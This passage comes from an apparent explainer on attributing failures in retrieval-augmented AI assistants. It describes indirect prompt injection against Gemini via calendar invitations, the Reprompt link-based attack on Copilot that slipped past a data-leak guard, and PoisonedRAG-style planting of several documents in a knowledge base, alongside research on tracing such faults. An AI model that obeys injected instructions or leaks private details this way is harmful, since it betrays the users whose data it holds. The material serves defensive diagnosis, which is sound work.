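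The attack on Gemini followed the same path as EchoLeak, planting with indirect prompt injection. The failure could be classed as retrieval trust, because Gemini accepted an outsider's text as context, or as output handling, because it created an event containing private information without asking the user. According to Miggo, a separate model that Google uses to detect malicious instructions also missed the text, so a guardrail fault contributed. Retrieval would be awkward to fix, because a calendar assistant that ignored every outside invitation would be of little use. Asking the user before writing private details into a shared event seems less disruptive, but the public reports don't give success rates with and without that step.

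In the same month, the security company Varonis described Reprompt, a flaw in the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot. When a victim clicked a link, Copilot opened with a request already filled in and carried it out as if the victim had typed it. The attacker's server then sent further instructions. Varonis reported that Copilot's protection against leaking data covered only the initial request. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too.

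Reprompt doesn't fit the three paths neatly, since nobody planted a document in a knowledge base and the attack ran in the victim's session. Its opening step is closest to retrieval abuse, because the attacker's text entered the context through a route that the application trusted, and a guardrail bypass followed. Which part of the application failed is also debatable. Treating the text of a link as the user's own request could count as a retrieval-trust failure, or as the prompt-construction weakness that MITRE describes in CWE-1427. The later failure was in output handling if Microsoft's check never ran on later requests, or in the guardrail if the check ran and made a mistake. Deciding would require access to Copilot's logs and a working copy of the old version.

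### Why a single label can mislead

A full replay of the worked example takes 1,600 runs, so developers may prefer to read the log and assign a cause. *RAGExplorer* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) automates this for wrong answers, using a series of checks to give each one a primary failure. After two checks on unanswerable questions and answer format, the program examines the passages that went to the reranker. If they contain less than 70% of the evidence needed, it attributes the failure to retrieval. If they contain enough, but less than 70% of the evidence needed reached the generator, it attributes the failure to the selection of passages. It attributes the failure to the generator not using the evidence only when all of the evidence was in the prompt. A language model sorts the remaining cases.

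A fixed order of checks is quick and consistent, but it hides later faults behind earlier ones. In Tian and colleagues' own case study, one set-up split documents into overlapping chunks and another into non-overlapping ones, and both were about equally accurate. Without overlap, fewer failures were counted as retriever misses and more as passages lost during selection. Many of the same questions still failed, but one stage later. In the worked example above, the planted page was in the context every time the attack succeeded, so a program that checked retrieval first would always record a retrieval failure, while one that checked the email tool first would always record an output-handling failure.

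RAGExplorer also lets a developer remove a suspicious passage and generate the answer again. Tian and colleagues treat a change from a wrong answer to a right one as evidence that the passage caused the failure. But one new answer is weak evidence when a model's answers vary from run to run. Four experts rated the usefulness of the view that displays the failure labels at an average of 4.75 out of 5, but this rating doesn't measure whether the labels are correct.

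Counting failures at each stage avoids having to give every case a single label. For each of 500 questions, *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) recorded whether the right source was retrieved, whether the answer was in the prompt, and whether the generator gave it. With the smallest chunks, splitting and filtering the text destroyed the answers to 23 questions before retrieval, so no retriever could have recovered them.

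Even careful counts of failures by stage don't show which stage to change. In one of Muthyam's set-ups, increasing the number of retrieved passages from three to five raised the share of prompts that contained the answer from 76.6% to 81.8%, but the share of exactly correct answers fell from 49.6% to 19.6%. With five passages, the generator therefore had the answer and failed to give it for at least 62% of questions, compared with at least 27% with three. These count as generation failures, but many of them could be prevented by changing retrieval back to three passages.

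Muthyam suggests that the longer context may have overloaded the generator, or that the software may have truncated the context. The question came after the passages in the prompt, so a cut at the end could have removed part of the question. In that case, the fault would be in how the application assembles its prompt.

Neither study involved an attacker. Tian and colleagues diagnosed ordinary mistakes, and Muthyam corrupted retrieval by swapping passages for random ones. When the chance of replacing each passage rose from 10% to 30%, the average overlap between the generator's answers and the correct ones fell gradually, from 0.55 to 0.44. A planted page may do far more damage than a random passage, because an attacker writes it to rank well and to persuade.

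### How accurate is attribution when the true fault is known?

Real incidents don't come with a known correct answer about what failed, so Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) created the faults themselves in *When Failures Propagate*. Their benchmark, AgenticRAG-FP, published in August 2026, tests assistants that search several times, with each search depending on the results of the previous one. The researchers introduce a fault at a known step, let the assistant continue, and test whether four diagnostic methods can identify that step.

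The hardest faults to spot change a single fact in a retrieved document that otherwise remains relevant. In one example, the assistant had to find the president of a country, and the researchers replaced "East Timor" with a person's name at the second step. The assistant concluded that the documents didn't name the president. The four methods traced the fault to steps 1, 3, 2 and 1 respectively, so only the third method was correct.

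The next table shows how often each method identified the exact step for such faults. The results combine two models (GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) and two question sets.

| Method | How it works | Fault at step 1 (91 failures) | Fault at step 2 (51) | Fault at step 3 (35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Blames the earliest step whose documents lack the words of the correct answer | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
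| Language-model judge | Reads the record and names a step | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Frozen-step repair | Replaces one step's documents with clean ones and keeps the other steps | 0.88 | 0.59 | Not tested |
| Regeneration | Replaces one step's documents and lets the assistant redo the later steps | 0.92 | 0.14 | Not tested |

The coverage method scored perfectly on faults at the first step only because it marked that step as faulty every time. Early steps in a chain of searches rarely contain the final answer, even when they work correctly. If the method were tested only on faults at step 1, it would appear to make no mistakes.

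At step 2, frozen-step repair did better than the judge, but the sample is too small to rule out chance (p = 0.33). Only the repair method was right in 11 cases, and only the judge was right in six. Neither method's accuracy is strong, since a random guess among two or three steps would be right a third to half of the time.

Regeneration did badly at step 2, probably because repairing step 1 could also lead to a correct answer. The researchers had altered only the assistant's copy of a document, so when the method repaired step 1 and let the assistant search again, the assistant could find the true fact in the unaltered collection at step 2. The method tried the earliest step first and stopped at the first repair that worked, so it would then attribute the failure to step 1. To avoid this error, a tester replaying an attack should keep the planted page in the collection and try every repair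 instead of stopping at the first success.

Frozen-step repair can make the opposite error, attributing an early fault to a later step. If the early fault led the assistant to search for the wrong thing later, cleaning the early documents doesn't change the later search results, so the answer stays wrong. Cleaning a later step may then restore the answer.

All four methods also received the correct answer, which an investigator may not have. Someone investigating a doubtful answer about safety rules, for example, may first have to find out whether it was false. A tester tracing a leak can avoid this problem by using a canary, which shows immediately whether a replay succeeded.

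Pothuru and colleagues also stress that their accuracies cover only runs in which the final answer was wrong. The assistant recovered from about 70% of the altered facts at steps 1 and 2 and 27% at step 3. They haven't yet measured how often the assistant would have failed on a rerun without any new fault, so some failures may have had nothing to do with the altered fact. They also leave lasting corruption of the collection, which is what a planted document causes, to future work. Their figures therefore show how difficult attribution can be, but they aren't error rates for investigations of attacks.

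### Tracing a false answer to a planted document

After a poisoning attack, an operator also needs to find the documents responsible. Searching for the false claim may miss them. Pothuru and colleagues found the altered text in only 60 of 527 answers, while another 117 answers were wrong in other ways. An altered fact can apparently cause a wrong answer without appearing in it.

Two papers from 2025 deal with deliberate poisoning. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* proposes RAGForensics, which starts from a reported false answer, retrieves texts from the knowledge base in rounds, and uses a language model to judge which of them could have caused the answer. The method in *Who Taught the Lie?* scores each candidate text by how highly it ranks for the question, how closely its meaning matches, and how much it influences the answer, then groups the scores to separate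 planted texts from genuine ones. Both methods work only after someone notices and reports a false answer, and neither identifies the control that should have kept the planted texts out.

Removing one document at a time, as RAGuard does, has the same problem as the two overlapping repairs. PoisonedRAG plants five documents for each question. If any two of them are enough to change the answer, removing only one leaves the answer false, so each document seems harmless. The investigator has to remove documents in groups to find them all. Deleting all five ends this incident, but the employee can plant five more if the assistant still uses the shared folder to answer questions about expenses.
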